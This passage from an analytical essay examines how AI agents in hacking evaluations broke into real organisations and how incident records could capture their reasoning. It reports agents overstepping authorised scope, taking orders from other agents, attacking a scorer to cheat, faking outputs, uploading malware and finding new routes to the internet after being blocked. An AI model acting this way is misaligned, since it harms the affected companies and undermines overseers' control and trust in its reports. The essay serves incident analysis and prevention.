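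| Contextual | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198 | Rewards for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| Contextual | Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests | Monitoring of all training runs and tests in which the more capable models use tools |
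| Cognitive | Agents accepted goals and permissions from other agents | Training to distrust unauthorized instructions |

The second row shows a cause that no incident database would capture. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. As they spent more effort, some tried riskier methods. Someone who knew only that an agent had broken into a company might strengthen the test's isolation but leave the impossible tasks in place.

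Irregular's account of its own mistake was less helpful. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the contractor blamed human oversight for the overlap between the fictional company's name and a real web address, but also said that the address was not widely known and that new addresses can appear after someone has designed a test. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these are three different causes and only one can be the actual cause. Irregular proposed to keep rechecking its tests, which would directly address only the problem of new addresses.

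Irregular also argued that the cases its customers made public came from one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward replied that a shared root cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He is right about the count, since separate organizations suffered separate break-ins. But grouping the cases by cause helps prevention, because one repair at Irregular could protect the targets of several companies' tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) similarly argues that one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four laboratories losing control of their models would be evidence of what models can do.

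The supplier's mistake explains only part of what happened, because the models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of the runs that reached one company. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model and Gemini both stopped. Anthropic cautions that its cases were not a controlled comparison, but they are still a reason to work on the models as well as the test environment. A record listing only "misconfiguration" would omit the models' behavior.

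### Whether a model can have intent

Companies can describe these differences in detail because the models write out their reasoning as they work. Some of that text would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written it. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent described its actions as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but continued in order to find a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorization. Other agents called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

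Under the Model Penal Code, a person who broke into a company after writing such notes would probably have acted knowingly. That doesn't settle whether a model can be guilty, but engineers don't need to know. It may be enough for them that an agent pursues a goal, represents the likely consequences of an action and chooses among alternatives. If so, its reasons help predict what it will do after a repair.

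The Hugging Face attack shows why those reasons matter. In July, OpenAI said that its models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. But Greenblatt reports that METR and Redwood, which had about 1,300 transcripts, found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Most agents already had the answer they needed but thought the scorer would reject it as the product of cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for that. An engineer who relied on OpenAI's explanation might have hidden the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

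Treating this text as evidence of intent is open to two good objections. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its actions. The logs can also be false, and more than 7% of the transcripts METR and Redwood examined contained incorrect outputs that agents had deliberately faked. These fakes were easy to notice, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but future agents may be more skillful. In October, METR argued that the tools for observing AI systems should be treated as security-critical infrastructure. Investigators can at least compare the model's stated reason with the rest of the log, as they can with a user's pretext.

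Anthropic's disclosure also shows how hard it is to summarize a model's reasons. The company says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that models that recognized a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real, but Anthropic's detailed account reports that assumption in only two of them. "Mistaken belief" might be a fair label for those two, but a careful editor would mark the others "unclear" until Anthropic published more.

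One scheme already records what a model knew. METR (2026) rates agent incidents on two scales. "Overreach" measures how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what its user intended, and "deceptiveness" measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR gives examples of observable behavior for both, such as circumventing a safeguard or erasing evidence. Raters must still judge what the model believed to decide whether it acted "knowingly". For example, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Earlier in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". If a rater accepts that it believed the registry was simulated when it uploaded the software, the overreach score should be low despite the serious effects.

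Incident databases would do better to record a model's reasoning separately from any person's intent. An editor could note whether the model apparently believed its situation was real or simulated, or whether its belief was unclear, along with the reason it gave for continuing, and quote the model for each. These entries would distinguish Opus 4.7 from Mythos 5. Labeling both incidents "unintentional" would hide the difference, and "intentional" might suggest that Anthropic had ordered an attack.

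Separate fields would also make disclosure depend less on how companies judge their models. Google told *The Wall Street Journal* that it hadn't disclosed Gemini's break-ins because it considered them a case of "mistaken identity", not misalignment (a conflict between a model's behavior and its developer's aims). Even if that describes Gemini's reasoning accurately, it is a poor reason to withhold them. Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July, but disclosure would also have let engineers at companies that use other contractors check their tests for fictional names that match real ones.

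### Repairs against an opponent who adapts

The best engineering argument for recording human intent is that attackers adapt to fixes. Suppose a provider teaches its agent to reject the claim "the company hired me to test its security". An attacker could then claim to work in the company's IT department, or switch to another provider's agent. The attackers Anthropic calls GTG-50020 adapted in this way when they moved on to their victims' keys. A provider facing such attackers needs a fix that doesn't depend on one story or account, such as requiring proof of permission from the network's owner, and must keep watching for new methods.

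A repair can be narrower when an incident had no attacker, because nobody is trying to get around it. If an agent deletes a database because someone mistakenly gave it access to the live system, removing that access should prevent a repeat until somebody restores it. Engineers who don't know whether an incident had an attacker may therefore choose a repair that is too narrow, or spend heavily on defenses they don't need.

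But a repair can also fail when there is no human attacker, as happened at OpenAI. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' activity caused an outage in one of the company's internal services. The security team blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed with the same difficult tasks, and the agents kept trying to complete them. By July 8, they had found new ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another.

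The repair also failed because it addressed only part of the problem. Another team had seen an agent use the unauthorized message board in late May, but the people in charge of the July response didn't realize how much the agents' communication mattered. If they had seen a record of the earlier behavior, they might have treated the outage as a symptom.

How likely a fix is to hold depends on whether the person or system behind the incident will look for a way around it, and malice is only one reason to do so. An incident record could include a field called "tried another method after being blocked", with the values yes, no and unknown. Investigators can often fill it in from logs without establishing a motive. The field would group AI agents that keep trying with criminals who do the same, and would group an agent that merely had the wrong access with other accidents.

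It would also help engineers decide when containment isn't enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The alternative is to make agents less likely to search for a way out. OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same hacking tasks, and found that the rate of compromise can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

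Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after learning what the agents had done. An adaptive agent may try something that the next monitor was not designed to detect.
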